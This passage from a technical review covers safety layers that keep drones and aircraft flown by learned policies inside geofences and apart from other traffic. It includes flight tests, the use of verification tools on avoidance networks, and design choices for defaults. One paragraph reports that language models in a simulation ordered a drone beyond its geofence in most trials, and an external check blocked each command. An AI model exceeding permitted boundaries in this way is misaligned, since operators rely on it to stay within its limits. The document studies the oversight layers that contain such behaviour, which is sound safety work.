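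The turn radius plays the same part here as the stopping distance does for a drone. Let $d$ be the distance to a straight fence and $\theta$ the angle at which the aircraft approaches it, from 0° for flight along the fence to 90° for flight straight at it. If we ignore the time needed to roll, the turn away uses up $R(1 - \cos\theta)$ of that distance, which gives the barrier function

$$h = d - R(1 - \cos\theta)$$

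An aircraft approaching the fence at 30° needs about 320 m. At 60° it needs 1.2 km, and head-on it needs the full 2.4 km. An aircraft flying along the fence needs no distance beyond the allowance for error.

In a keep-in square with sides of 10 km, the aircraft can head in any direction only if it is at least 2.4 km from every side. That leaves a central square 5.3 km wide, or 28 per cent of the area. Corners reduce this area further, because an aircraft flying diagonally into one has to turn through 135° before it is clear of both walls, and must begin the turn 4.0 km from each. The aircraft can still use the outer part of the square, but only on headings that leave room for the turn. In a corridor less than 4.7 km wide, it cannot reverse direction with this turn.

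Flying more slowly greatly reduces the turn radius, which grows with the square of the speed. At 100 m/s the radius is about 590 m. Banking more steeply also reduces it, but increases the load on the pilot. A level turn at 75° and 200 m/s has a radius of 1.1 km and subjects the pilot to 3.9 g.

A barrier function that omits the bank angle can lead to a command that no real aeroplane could carry out. In one simulation, Molnar and colleagues used a barrier that contained the aircraft's position and velocity. Thrust and pitch change the velocity directly, but roll changes it only later, through the turn that follows. Roll therefore dropped out of the barrier condition, and the filter satisfied the condition by slowing the aircraft until it stopped in front of the fence.

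To fix this, they calculated the turn rate that would keep the aircraft safe and subtracted a penalty from the barrier when the actual turn rate differed from it. Roll now affected the barrier, so the filter could use roll. In the next simulation, the aircraft climbed and turned left to avoid another aircraft, then turned right to stay inside two fences. But the method set no limits on the commands. The researchers chose settings that kept the commands reasonable in these simulations, but they did not prove that a real aircraft could always follow them.

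### Safeguard, a fence outside the autopilot

Stevens and Atkins (2016), in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, point out that autopilots of the time ran their geofences on the same hardware and software as their other functions. A fault that sends such a drone off course can also disable its geofence. In August 2010, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered the protected airspace around Washington. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, cite this incident as an example of the hazard that NASA's Safeguard addresses.

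Safeguard is a separate unit that engineers can attach to almost any small drone. It has its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter, and can get a second position estimate from ground transmitters where buildings block satellite signals. Before the flight, the operator loads one keep-in region and any number of keep-out regions, each a polygon with a floor and a ceiling.

Safeguard maintains three boundaries around each region. The hard boundary is the fence itself. The terminate boundary lies a distance $\varepsilon$ from the fence on the permitted side, where $\varepsilon$ is the farthest the drone could travel after losing all motor power. The warning boundary lies $\rho\varepsilon$ from the fence on the same side, where $\rho$ is a multiplier greater than one that the operator chooses. Both distances change during the flight. Ignoring air resistance and wind, a drone that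 loses power at an altitude of 60 m while flying at 20 m/s would fall for 3.5 seconds and land 70 m ahead. With $\rho$ = 1.5, Safeguard would send its warning 105 m from the fence and its termination signal at 70 m.

The warning gives the autopilot a chance to turn back, and the termination signal can cut the power. This is a recoverability check in which the backup manoeuvre is simply to fall and land inside the fence. Falling doesn't depend on the autopilot, so it works even if the autopilot has failed. But the fence rule doesn't account for people under the drone. Dill and colleagues consider a power cut acceptable over an uninhabited field and suggest a more elaborate way to end the flight, such as a parachute, near populated areas.

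Safeguard does so little that its developers could verify much of it. They wrote formal specifications for its main functions and proved that many of the smaller functions inside them were correct, including one that checks whether a line from the drone crosses an edge of the polygon. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the team also compared the code with the specification at 200 points in each of 500 polygons. They checked that the two disagreed only very close to an edge. Young, Dill and colleagues report that the software also passed verification to NASA's Class B standard, which covers mission-critical software for uncrewed spacecraft.

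The flight evidence is less complete. In many of the early flights, the termination signal triggered a landing instead of a power cut, to save the test vehicles. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes 115 later flights between 2021 and 2023, mostly with an eight-rotor drone that carried Safeguard among several other monitors. If the drone's predicted path after a total power loss crossed the fence, the system ordered an immediate landing. In the two flights that the paper analyses in detail, however, virtual buildings, virtual crowds, a low battery and a weak radio signal triggered the interventions, not the fence. The landing order also went to the ordinary autopilot, and Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full design would need an independent controller in case the autopilot failed.

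### Fixed distance or learned trigger

A power cut or a parachute ends the mission, so the safety layer should not trigger either one too early. In 2020 Lazarus and colleagues asked whether a learned rule could time the trigger better than a rule based on a fixed distance. Their simulated six-rotor drone flew a route of four waypoints inside a box-shaped fence. They set the random winds so that the drone left the box on about a quarter of flights without a safety layer.

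The baseline rule opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a distance $\delta$ of the fence, regardless of its speed or direction. The braking drone of the earlier examples needs 65 m of clearance at 20 m/s but 22.5 m at 10 m/s, and much less if it is flying along the fence. Any single $\delta$ will therefore be too short for some approaches or longer than necessary for others.

The alternative came from Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action. The layer had two actions, continue and deploy, and chose the one with the higher estimate. The simulator tracked more than 250 variables, but each estimate was a weighted sum of only nine quantities: distance to the fence in three directions, speed in three directions, wind in two directions, and whether the parachute was already open.

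The reward was 0 while the drone stayed inside, $-\alpha$ for opening the parachute and −1 for leaving the box. If we ignore discounting, the best rule under this reward opens the parachute when doing so lowers the chance of leaving by more than $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, it would leave the parachute closed at a 9 per cent chance of crossing the fence, to save the mission. A finite penalty thus causes the same problem in the safety layer as in the policy.

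Training was difficult because reinforcement learning has to try random actions, and the parachute opens only once. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of randomly opening the parachute, fewer than 1 in 100 flights of 500 steps would finish with it still closed. In the first attempts, the parachute opened on every flight, so the learning program had no completed missions to learn from. The researchers solved this by estimating the starting weights from flights that used the fixed-distance rule.

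Lazarus and colleagues then tried a range of values for $\delta$ and $\alpha$ in the same random winds. They plotted how often the parachute opened against how often the drone stayed inside, and the learned rule did consistently better. The result comes from one route in one simulator, and the simulated parachute slowed only the drone's vertical motion. The experiment is good evidence for including velocity and wind in the trigger. It does not show that the trigger has to be learned, since a layer that simulates its backup manoeuvre accounts for velocity without training.

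### A racing drone at 104 km/h

Singletary, Swann and colleagues tested that approach on a quadrotor with a human pilot. The layer blended the pilot's commands with a braking manoeuvre. In the main test, the pilot flew toward a virtual wall at 104 km/h. The drone began to brake 15 m from the wall and stopped 1.7 m short of it, although the pilot kept trying to fly through it. This implies an average deceleration of about 31 m/s², more than 3 g, and the drone tilted to nearly 90° to brake that hard. A drone that brakes at 4 m/s² would have needed 104 m to stop from the same speed.

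In a second test, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 m, as if the radio link had failed. The drone fell until it reached 60 km/h, and the layer then stopped it 1.8 m above the ground. The virtual floor was at 0.5 m. The paper plots four more flights in which the pilot flew toward a wall or floor two to four times per flight, and the drone stayed inside every time. The whole calculation took about 0.35 milliseconds on a ten-gram microcontroller.

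Two refinements made blending practical. The backup manoeuvre moves the drone a little way back from the wall instead of merely stopping it, because a drone that stopped at the wall would stay under the backup's control and the pilot could not fly it away. The layer also divides the margin by the speed towards the wall, $v_\perp$, so that the backup's share of the command becomes

$$\lambda = e^{-\beta h_I / v_\perp}$$

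for a drone that is inside the limit and approaching it. With plain blending, a drone flying along the fence brakes for no reason. Here $v_\perp$ is zero in that case, so the backup's share is zero too.

### The F-16 flights

Singletary and colleagues then tested the method on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. They flew five flights, with 14 test points, between 9 and 20 September 2024. The layer controlled two commands, roll rate and load factor, which is the force on the pilot in multiples of g. Its backup manoeuvre was a level 180° turn in whichever direction was shorter. The turn takes the aircraft away from a fence and, because it is level, also keeps it from reaching the floor or ceiling.

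The aircraft model used to simulate the backup had eight variables, treated the aircraft as a point, ignored wind and assumed that the aircraft always faces exactly where it is going. For the geofence, the layer converted distance into time to collision, much as the racing drone's layer divided by closing speed.

In the altitude test, the pilot tried to push through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then a floor at 18,700 feet. In the first geofence test, the aircraft flew straight at the fence, and the layer gradually banked it until it was flying alongside. The pilot then rolled hard towards the fence for about 25 seconds, but the layer took almost complete control and held the aircraft parallel to the fence.

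Later tests combined the rules. In one, the pilot approached the fence while descending towards the floor, and the layer banked the aircraft to about 60° while raising its nose. In another, which added a limit of 4 g, the layer banked the aircraft to 75°. A level turn at that angle needs 3.9 g, so the load limit left almost no room for a tighter one. When the pilot flew away from the fence, the layer returned control. The pilot then banked the other way and dived at the fence again, and the layer turned the aircraft away again. It also let the pilot pull up from the floor, but limited the pull-up to 4 g. In the last scenario, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the rules for ten minutes.

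The aircraft never crossed the geofence, the floor or the ceiling, but it briefly exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g. The layer enforced those limits by capping the command, assuming that the aircraft's response would approach the commanded value without overshooting, but the real response was more complicated. Singletary and colleagues say that a margin on the cap or a more detailed model of the response would remove the error.

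The other flaws concerned handling. The aircraft bounced near the altitude limits because control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup. The layer also began to intervene well above the floor, earlier than necessary. A sharper blend could reduce the bouncing but would leave the pilot less control near the limit, and the team had prioritized the pilot's control.

*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Das and colleagues, 2025) traces the oscillation to the fixed formula for $\lambda$, which depends on the margin but not on the command from the pilot or policy. The paper's layer instead calculates the smallest share for the backup that still satisfies the barrier condition. Nobody had yet flown the method on a real aircraft, but in a simulation of a fixed-wing aircraft pushing against a geofence, it let the aircraft fly smoothly along the fence, whereas ordinary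 blending made the aircraft rock from side to side. The method requires calculating how the simulated backup path would respond to a change in command. For a model with eight variables, this means solving 24 equations at each step, compared with 72 for the usual projection method.

### From a human pilot to a learned policy

Humans piloted both the racing-drone flights and the F-16 flights. Singletary and colleagues say their system is also suitable for AI pilots, and an AI pilot can fly the VISTA.

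The proof partly supports the wider claim, because it covers any source of commands, even an adversarial one, as long as a small change in the aircraft's state cannot make the command jump. Common neural networks that output a continuous roll rate meet this condition. A policy that chooses among fixed commands, such as hard left, straight on and hard right, does not, because a tiny change in position can switch it from one extreme to the other. Such a policy would need a different proof or a smoothing stage before the safety layer.

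A learned policy could also expose errors in the aircraft model that a pilot would not, because it can reverse its command in every control cycle, while a pilot moves the stick fairly slowly. The load-factor overshoots occurred because the simple model differed from the aircraft's real response, and rapid reversals could increase that difference. The layer did not control airspeed, and Singletary and colleagues report rapid losses of speed in some tests. A learned policy would have to manage speed reliably, or the layer would need another rule.

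The pilot's deliberate attempts to leave the permitted airspace are still valuable evidence, since few policies would try so persistently. But the commands in these flights lack variety. Engineers could add it fairly easily by replaying recorded policy outputs, including rapid reversals, through the same layer, first in simulation and then in flight.

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, provide some evidence that a geofence can hold against learned models, though for a much easier task. They had language models fly simulated drones by issuing commands such as "fly to this point". In 110 trials, they asked a model to send the drone to a point 50 km away, outside the fence. The models declined in 48 trials and issued the command in the other 62, and a separate program refused all 62 commands. That program only had to compare a destination with a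 two-dimensional map before the drone moved, while an ordinary autopilot handled the flying. A layer supervising a policy that controls roll and thrust directly must judge in every control cycle whether the aircraft can still turn or stop in time.

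## Minimum separation: keeping aircraft apart

The boundary around another aircraft moves with that aircraft, whereas a geofence is fixed. The other aircraft, called the intruder regardless of fault, can also change course without warning. An intruder that can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction may be 25 m from its predicted position after five seconds and 100 m after ten.

This weakens the backup manoeuvres that work for fences. Hovering just inside a fence keeps a drone safe until its battery runs out, but hovering in the path of a helicopter does not. Unless the drone can outrun every intruder, whether its state is recoverable depends on what the intruder does next, so any guarantee of separation has to assume something about how the intruder will fly.

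### Well clear and near mid-air collision

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes three stages of protection: planning that keeps routes apart, separation during the flight, and collision avoidance in roughly the last minute. Two distances matter in the later stages. An aircraft is *well clear* if it is far enough from others that nobody has to take urgent action. In a *near mid-air collision* (NMAC), aircraft pass much closer together. Researchers count NMACs in safety studies because actual collisions are too rare to measure.

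Pilots judge by eye whether they are well clear, and their rules give no number. An autonomous system needs one. These are the usual values:

| Rule | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Well clear, large uncrewed aircraft near other traffic | 4,000 ft (1,220 m) | 450 ft (137 m) |
| Well clear, small drone near a crewed aircraft | 2,000 ft (610 m) | 250 ft (76 m) |
| NMAC, airliners and other crewed aircraft | 500 ft (152 m) | 100 ft (30 m) |
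| NMAC, two small drones (a research proposal) | 50 ft (15 m) | 15 ft (4.6 m) |

Two aircraft break one of these rules only if they are inside both the horizontal and vertical limits at once, so 200 feet of vertical separation is enough to avoid an NMAC between airliners even if one passes directly over the other. Air traffic controllers normally keep airliners much further apart, at least three or five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

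The rule for large uncrewed aircraft also includes a time limit. An intruder on course to pass within 4,000 feet breaks the rule when it is about 35 seconds away, even if it is still several miles off. A safety layer needs a similar limit, because an intruder 500 m away may be a minute from a breach or only a few seconds.

### A barrier that counts closing speed

Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the vector from the drone to the intruder, $D$ the minimum separation and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{rel}}$ the intruder's velocity minus the drone's. The simplest barrier function is

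$$h_0 = |\mathbf{r}|^2 - D^2$$

which is positive when the aircraft are more than $D$ apart. Its rate of change is $2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{rel}}$. As with the plain distance to a fence, the commanded acceleration is missing from this expression, so the layer cannot use it to limit the command. Adding a multiple of the same quantity solves the problem:

$$h = |\mathbf{r}|^2 - D^2 + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{rel}}$$

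The product $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{rel}}$ is negative when the aircraft are closing, so a fast approach reduces $h$ while the distance is still large.

The constant $\alpha$ is a time in seconds. Since the new term equals $\alpha/2$ times the rate of change of $h_0$, keeping $h$ at or above zero means that

$$\frac{dh_0}{dt} \geq -\frac{2}{\alpha}\,h_0$$

This is the barrier condition used earlier for fences, with $\gamma = 2/\alpha$. One can also read $h$ as a cautious estimate of what $h_0$ will be in $\alpha/2$ seconds if neither aircraft changes velocity.

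For two aircraft flying straight at each other, a distance $d$ apart and closing at speed $c$, the formula becomes

$$h = d^2 - D^2 - \alpha d c$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the layer act earlier. With a closing speed of 40 m/s and a minimum separation of 100 m, $h$ reaches zero when the aircraft are 276 m apart if $\alpha$ is 6 s, and 500 m apart if $\alpha$ is 12 s.

A large $\alpha$ makes the layer intervene early, sometimes unnecessarily. If two drones fly in opposite directions along parallel tracks 150 m apart, they will pass at a legal distance, but with $\alpha$ = 12 s the layer intervenes when they are still more than 450 m from passing. It stays inactive only if $\alpha$ is below about 5.6 s. But a small $\alpha$ can require more braking than the drone can produce. In the head-on case, staying at $h = 0$ takes 3.5 m/s² of braking with $\alpha$ = 12 s and 7.5 m/s² with $\alpha$ = 6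 s. A drone that can brake at 4 m/s² therefore needs either the larger value, with its unnecessary interventions, or a barrier that also predicts how far apart the aircraft will pass.

The rate of change of $h$ shows where the intruder comes in:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = 2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{rel}} + \alpha\left(|\mathbf{v}_{\text{rel}}|^2 + \mathbf{r}\cdot(\mathbf{a}_{\text{int}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{own}})\right)$$

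The layer controls the drone's own acceleration, $\mathbf{a}_{\text{own}}$, but not the intruder's, $\mathbf{a}_{\text{int}}$. If the intruder accelerates towards the drone at 2 m/s², the drone needs another 2 m/s² to compensate. This raises the required acceleration from 3.5 to 5.5 m/s², which is more than the drone can produce. A layer that assumes the intruder will hold a constant velocity may therefore act too late, but assuming the worst case will make it avoid aircraft that pose no threat.

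### Two drones head-on

Two drones 500 m apart fly straight at each other, each at 20 m/s, with a minimum separation of 100 m. The distance between them shrinks at 40 m/s, so they close the 400 m margin and breach the minimum in 10 seconds.

If one drone can only change its speed, it brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after five seconds. The gap is now 350 m, and the other drone is still approaching at 20 m/s. The breach comes 12.5 seconds later, 17.5 seconds after the start, so braking has delayed it by 7.5 seconds. With $\alpha$ = 12 s, the barrier requires a closing speed below 20 m/s once the gap is less than 276 m, but a drone that has already stopped cannot reduce the closing speed any further. If both drones brake to a hover, they stay 400 m apart, but neither can continue, and fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover.

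The set of available actions must therefore include an escape, such as the level turn from the fence example, with its radius of 100 m. If the other drone flies straight on, the turn keeps the two at least 100 m apart as long as it begins before the gap falls to 295 m. A half-second delay raises that threshold to 315 m, which leaves 4.6 seconds to decide. A climb may be easier if the rule also accepts 30 m of vertical separation, which takes ten seconds at 3 m/s.

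Speed changes are more useful when paths cross. If the two drones approach the same point at right angles, each 400 m away, one can slow promptly from 20 to just under 14 m/s and let the other pass first, keeping them at least 100 m apart. But a speed change takes time to build up distance. Katz and colleagues report that in studies of quadrotors and similar aircraft, speed changes had limited benefit in the last stage before a collision, and possibly more when the aircraft were further apart.

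### Several aircraft at once

Each additional aircraft leaves fewer escape headings. A drone hovering 200 m away, with 100 m of separation required, blocks every heading within 30° of it, an arc of 60°. Three such drones can block half of all headings, and six evenly spaced ones block all of them. Moving aircraft can block more. In the head-on example, the oncoming drone blocks an arc of 46° at 500 m and 120° at 200 m, even if we ignore the time needed to turn. A fence on one side may block another 180°.

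In a layer that projects commands, every intruder adds a constraint on the drone's acceleration, and there may be no command that satisfies them all. An intruder ahead requires braking, while a faster one behind requires acceleration, and only a turn or a climb helps with both. The smooth minimum that Molnar and colleagues use can combine the margins for all intruders into one number, but it cannot produce a safe command when none exists. A layer has to intervene earlier in dense traffic, while several escape maneuvers are still possible.

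### Checking a network's plan against a backup

A learned policy can help keep aircraft apart by proposing a whole route, which a conventional program can check before the aircraft flies it. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) describe such a policy, which Boeing developed for a single-engine Cessna 208. They trained it in a simplified two-dimensional simulation for 100 million steps, about three years of simulated flying. They limited the simulated aircraft to turns of 3° a second, although the real one can manage 5°, so that the Cessna could follow any route the policy produced.

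In use, the program runs the policy forward in the same simple simulation and turns the result into 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart. This takes less than 60 milliseconds. Sending the policy's turn commands directly to the aircraft was unreliable and caused oscillations, whereas an ordinary autopilot could follow waypoints and correct small errors.

In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the policy avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98 per cent of the time. Most failures began with the aircraft already too close together. But the intruder always flew straight and never reacted, and the policy knew both aircraft's positions exactly. Even under these conditions, Osipychev and colleagues considered the failure rate too high for the system to work alone and called for an additional safety layer.

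*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the safety layer that Collins Aerospace built for flight tests with Boeing. When the aircraft's traffic sensor raises an alert, the network and a conventional backup planner each produce an avoidance route. The layer predicts the intruder's path, compares both routes with it and selects one. A checked backup route is therefore ready before it is needed.

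The tests used two real aircraft and included encounters from various directions, a moving storm cell and repeated planning to extend the check further into the future. In one test, the team deliberately installed a defective network. This test is the most relevant, because testing a safety layer with a well-behaved policy reveals little about the layer. Cofer's slides list the test without giving its result or any separation distances. Cofer's talk abstract in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* makes a stronger claim, describing the layer as guaranteeing that the network showed no unintended behaviour.

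That guarantee holds only if the intruder flies roughly as predicted and at least one of the two routes is safe. Twenty waypoints cover 400 seconds, during which an intruder at 60 m/s travels 24 km, so the later part of any prediction is little more than a guess. Frequent replanning helps if the aircraft still has room to follow the new plan.

### What the Marabou verifier found

Collins and Boeing also analysed one of the avoidance networks with Marabou, a program that checks whether any input in a given range produces a specified output, such as a left turn, and either finds an example or proves that none exists. This network controlled only the turn rate and had two hidden layers of 64 units. The policy that Osipychev and colleagues described had two layers of 256, so the 98 per cent success rate may not apply to the network that Marabou checked.

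The minimum separation was 2,000 m. The team checked whether the network could command a turn that let an intruder at exactly that distance get closer. They counted only cases that a turn within the aircraft's limits would have prevented. Using Marabou, they found violations for every intruder direction they sampled. According to Cofer's summary, the network always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

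The team then tried six typical encounters, including a head-on approach and an overtaking intruder, and found that the network could depart from the expected behaviour in five of them. The network was also sensitive to small input errors. At one of five test points, changing the scaled inputs by 0.02 switched its command from a hard left turn to a right turn.

These results concern single decisions in chosen situations, so they do not show how often a flight would reach such a situation or whether the next few decisions would correct the mistake. But they explain how a policy can score well on average and fail where separation is tightest. A policy that usually keeps its distance gets little training at the minimum distance, and the team concluded that training had covered these situations too thinly. A safety layer therefore has to act in the situations where the policy has had the least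 training.

Neural networks can pass such checks. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) examined five of the 45 networks in a benchmark based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, along with the logic that switches between them. The verification tools proved the aircraft safe in every proposed scenario, even with some uncertainty about its starting position. Those networks had learned to reproduce a complete table of correct responses, while the Boeing network learned by trial and error. The ACAS Xu study also followed whole encounters, whereas the check on the Boeing network tested single decisions.

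### Letting a network choose among verified manoeuvres

A stricter arrangement lets the network choose only from a list of options. Balachandran, Bajaj and colleagues describe such a system, from NASA, in *A Learning-Based Guidance Selection Mechanism for a Formally Verified Sense and Avoid Algorithm*. Its core is DAIDALUS, a program that calculates which headings, speeds, climb rates and altitudes would keep the drone well clear of other aircraft. NASA researchers had formally verified DAIDALUS's algorithms with a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

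The network receives the intruder's relative position and velocity and chooses one of the four kinds of manoeuvre. DAIDALUS then supplies the heading, speed, climb rate or altitude. The reward penalised loss of separation and departures from the planned route. A badly trained network could therefore send the drone on a needless detour, but any manoeuvre it picked from the verified ranges would still avoid the intruder if aircraft move as the program assumes.

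The simulations used an illustrative well-clear zone with a radius of 20 m and a height of 5 m. When the intruder was on course to pass within 15 m, the network changed the drone's speed in many encounters, because this kept the drone on its route. In roughly head-on encounters, it made the drone climb or descend, because no speed change could keep the intruder out of the zone. When the intruder would pass more than 15 m away, a small turn was the better choice.

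The head-on result also reveals a gap in the design. The network had to learn not to choose speed changes there, so they were still among its options. For the guarantee to hold, the layer must remove any kind of manoeuvre for which DAIDALUS finds no safe value, as a mask removes forbidden actions. Balachandran and colleagues point out that DAIDALUS does not account for geofences or obstacles, so another part of the system has to check them. They also point out that the network may keep switching between manoeuvres without settling on one, even though each is safe by itself. Their results were preliminary and came only from simulation.

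### Restricting a controller with proofs

The third arrangement lets the main controller act freely until the last moment at which a proven escape still exists. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues built such a layer for ACAS X, which uses a large table calculated by optimisation to advise pilots to climb or descend. They argue that the same method would work for a neural network, because the layer does not depend on how the controller selects actions.

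Their layer has seven escape plans, each consisting of one or two instructions, such as descending at 1,500 feet a minute and then at 2,500. Every second, it checks whether at least one plan would still work after another second of any action the main controller might take. If so, it does not interfere. If not, it allows the controller's advice only if that advice belongs to a plan that the proof shows to be safe, and otherwise substitutes advice that does. The calculation allows for a delay of several seconds before the pilot responds. It also treats the intruder's future height as a range that widens with time, so the proof covers every path within that range.

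To test the layer, the team simulated situations in which safe advice existed but ACAS X gave advice that could lead to an NMAC. An NMAC here means that the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically when one is directly above the other. When sensor noise stayed within the range assumed by the proof, the layer's advice prevented every NMAC. With noise outside that range, NMACs occurred in about 90 per cent of these encounters with ACAS X alone and about 45 per cent with the layer added. The layer performed even better without ACAS X.

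The difference is partly due to how the team connected the two. The combined version added the layer's output to the costs that ACAS X weighs when it chooses its advice, so other costs could outweigh it and the layer had no true veto.

In 500,000 more typical encounters, the combined system reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000, a 3.6 per cent reduction. The difference is less than twice the combined statistical uncertainty of the two figures, so it is weak evidence of a general improvement. The layer is useful mainly in rare situations, few of which appear in such a sample.

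The three arrangements respond differently if the policy chooses to fly straight on in the head-on drone example. The Collins layer would reject that route and use the backup planner's route if that is safe. In the NASA system, flying straight on is no longer an available action once DAIDALUS predicts a conflict. The proof-based layer would let the drone continue until about 315 m and then order the turn. This last approach interferes least with the mission but leaves the smallest safety margin if the other drone turns the same way.

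### Learned policies for denser traffic

In *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to guide ten simulated drones towards the same landing approach. The policy could change each drone's heading by up to 25° and its speed by up to half a knot every 50 seconds. All manoeuvres were horizontal, partly because the European height limit of 120 m leaves little room to climb.

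They compared it with a geometric method in which each drone makes the smallest velocity change that resolves a conflict. Over 10,000 simulated landings with a separation of 139 m, both methods averaged zero intrusions. The learned policy finished 25 per cent sooner but produced 0.015 per cent more outlying cases in which drones came too close. It had trained with twice the separation, 278 m, which gave it a margin in the test. A second policy, trained with a different learning algorithm, never learned the task and sent the drones into a holding pattern.

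Vlaskin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the outliers. The reward combined safety with efficiency, so the policy could allow an occasional intrusion in return for more direct routes, as can any policy trained with a finite penalty for intrusions. The policy also acted only every 50 seconds, while the geometric method acted every 10. Two drones flying straight towards each other, each at 20 m/s, close a 2 km gap in 50 seconds, so a policy this slow cannot be the last protection against a collision. It could still organise the traffic while a faster layer on each drone enforces the minimum separation.

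*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. Work closer to operational use relies on older methods. Sampson (2026) reports in *Reliable Robotics flight tests validate detect and avoid capability for uncrewed aircraft* that the company completed a test campaign for the US Federal Aviation Administration with large uncrewed aircraft in and around airports. Its detect-and-avoid system builds on ACAS X rather than a policy that learned separation by trial and error.

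## Permissive and restrictive defaults: what passes when the layer cannot tell

A safety layer may lack the data, the time or a good enough model to determine whether an action is safe. Designers have to decide in advance whether the layer will then allow the action (a permissive default) or block it (a restrictive default).

### Permissiveness when the model is correct

In the literature, "permissive" also has a second meaning. A maximally permissive layer blocks only actions that lead to an unrecoverable state, so every veto is necessary. This definition assumes a correct model and does not describe what a layer does when it cannot tell whether an action is safe. For the braking drone of the earlier examples, with no delay and an exact position, such a layer intervenes 50 m from the fence. The layer whose only backup was a level turn intervenes at 100 m, so it is not maximally permissive.

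Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the idea precise for vehicles whose movements depend partly on chance. Their rule limits the probability of a breach, say to 1 per cent per flight. A shield is sound if every policy it allows keeps to the limit. It is optimal if it also lets the vehicle follow any policy that keeps to the limit, with at most a small loss of reward.

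A shield that applies one threshold to each action separately can fail on both counts, so the paper's shield keeps a violation budget, the probability of a breach still allowed for the rest of the flight. Suppose the budget is 1 per cent, and an action leads to calm air nine times in ten and to a gust one time in ten. The flight may continue with a budget of 0.5 per cent in calm air and 5.5 per cent in the gust, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1. Each budget must be at least the smallest risk achievable from the state it applies to.

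A maximally permissive layer can still have a restrictive default. For example, it might allow every recoverable move while it has a position estimate, but order a hover as soon as the satellite signal fails. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the opposite combination. Because it has only one escape manoeuvre, it may take over from a pilot who could still have turned away, but it does nothing when its data are in doubt.

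The proof that a recoverability check keeps a vehicle safe holds only if the default is restrictive, meaning that the layer runs the backup whenever it cannot establish that the next state is recoverable.

### Four ways of not knowing

The right default depends partly on what the vehicle can do when the layer blocks an action. A drone flying at 20 m/s can stop, but a small fixed-wing aircraft flying at 25 m/s can only circle. At 30° of bank, each circle has a radius of 110 m and takes 28 seconds.

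If the position estimate disappears, a restrictive default makes the drone brake to a hover, but without a position to hold, it drifts with the wind. The fixed-wing aircraft can circle at a constant bank angle, but the circle moves with the air, so in a 5 m/s wind each lap ends 140 m downwind of the last. The time gained by either response depends on the distance to the fence.

If a calculation misses its deadline, the layer can start the backup at once and keep its guarantee, because it established in the previous cycle that the backup would work from the state the vehicle would reach next. Passing the policy's command instead could take the vehicle to a state from which the backup no longer works. A tenth of a second of braking slows the drone by 0.4 m/s, and in the same time the fixed-wing aircraft, rolling at 30° a second, banks by 3°. If the next calculation finishes on time, the policy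 resumes control and the interruption has had almost no effect.

A layer that blocks one action always has to substitute another, and it needs evidence that the substitute is safe. It may lack that evidence in a state outside its model. Suppose a gust carries the drone to 28 m/s and the layer's grid stops at 25. The table has no entry for any action at that speed, including braking. Braking is still a reasonable guess, because it brings the drone back to speeds that the model covers. An aeroplane may have no equally good guess. In a level turn at 60° of bank, its wings carry twice its weight, which raises its stalling speed by 41 per cent. If the layer replaced the policy's command with that turn, an aeroplane flying at 1.3 times its normal stalling speed would stall.

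*No action passes.* Every action may fail the layer's checks even when it has all the data it needs, sometimes because two rules or two aircraft conflict. Because the vehicle is moving, the layer cannot block everything and needs a fallback. For layers that correct an action after the policy has chosen it, Pranger and Könighofer leave the replacement to the user and mention braking or a "no-op", which changes nothing, as simple choices. A no-op may suit a hovering drone, but a fixed-wing aircraft would fly another 2.5 m towards whatever caused the problem in every cycle.

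Another common fallback, choosing the least risky action, can fail when a breach is certain. A drone 40 m from the fence at 20 m/s, with half a second of delay, will cross the fence whatever it does. With full braking it crosses at about 13 m/s and stops 20 m beyond the fence, and without braking it keeps going. Both actions have a breach probability of 1, so a shield that ranks actions only by that probability ranks them equally. The fallback also has to measure how bad the breach would be.

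### Counting false vetoes

The argument for a permissive default has three premises. Blocking a safe action disrupts the task and can be dangerous. People switch off systems that interfere too often, and then lose the protection entirely. The policy is nearly always right, so an action that the layer cannot judge is probably safe.

The cost of false vetoes depends on how often they happen and on what the layer does instead. With ten checks a second and one false alarm per 100,000 checks, the rate is

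$$10 \times 3{,}600 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 0.36 \text{ false vetoes per flight hour}$$

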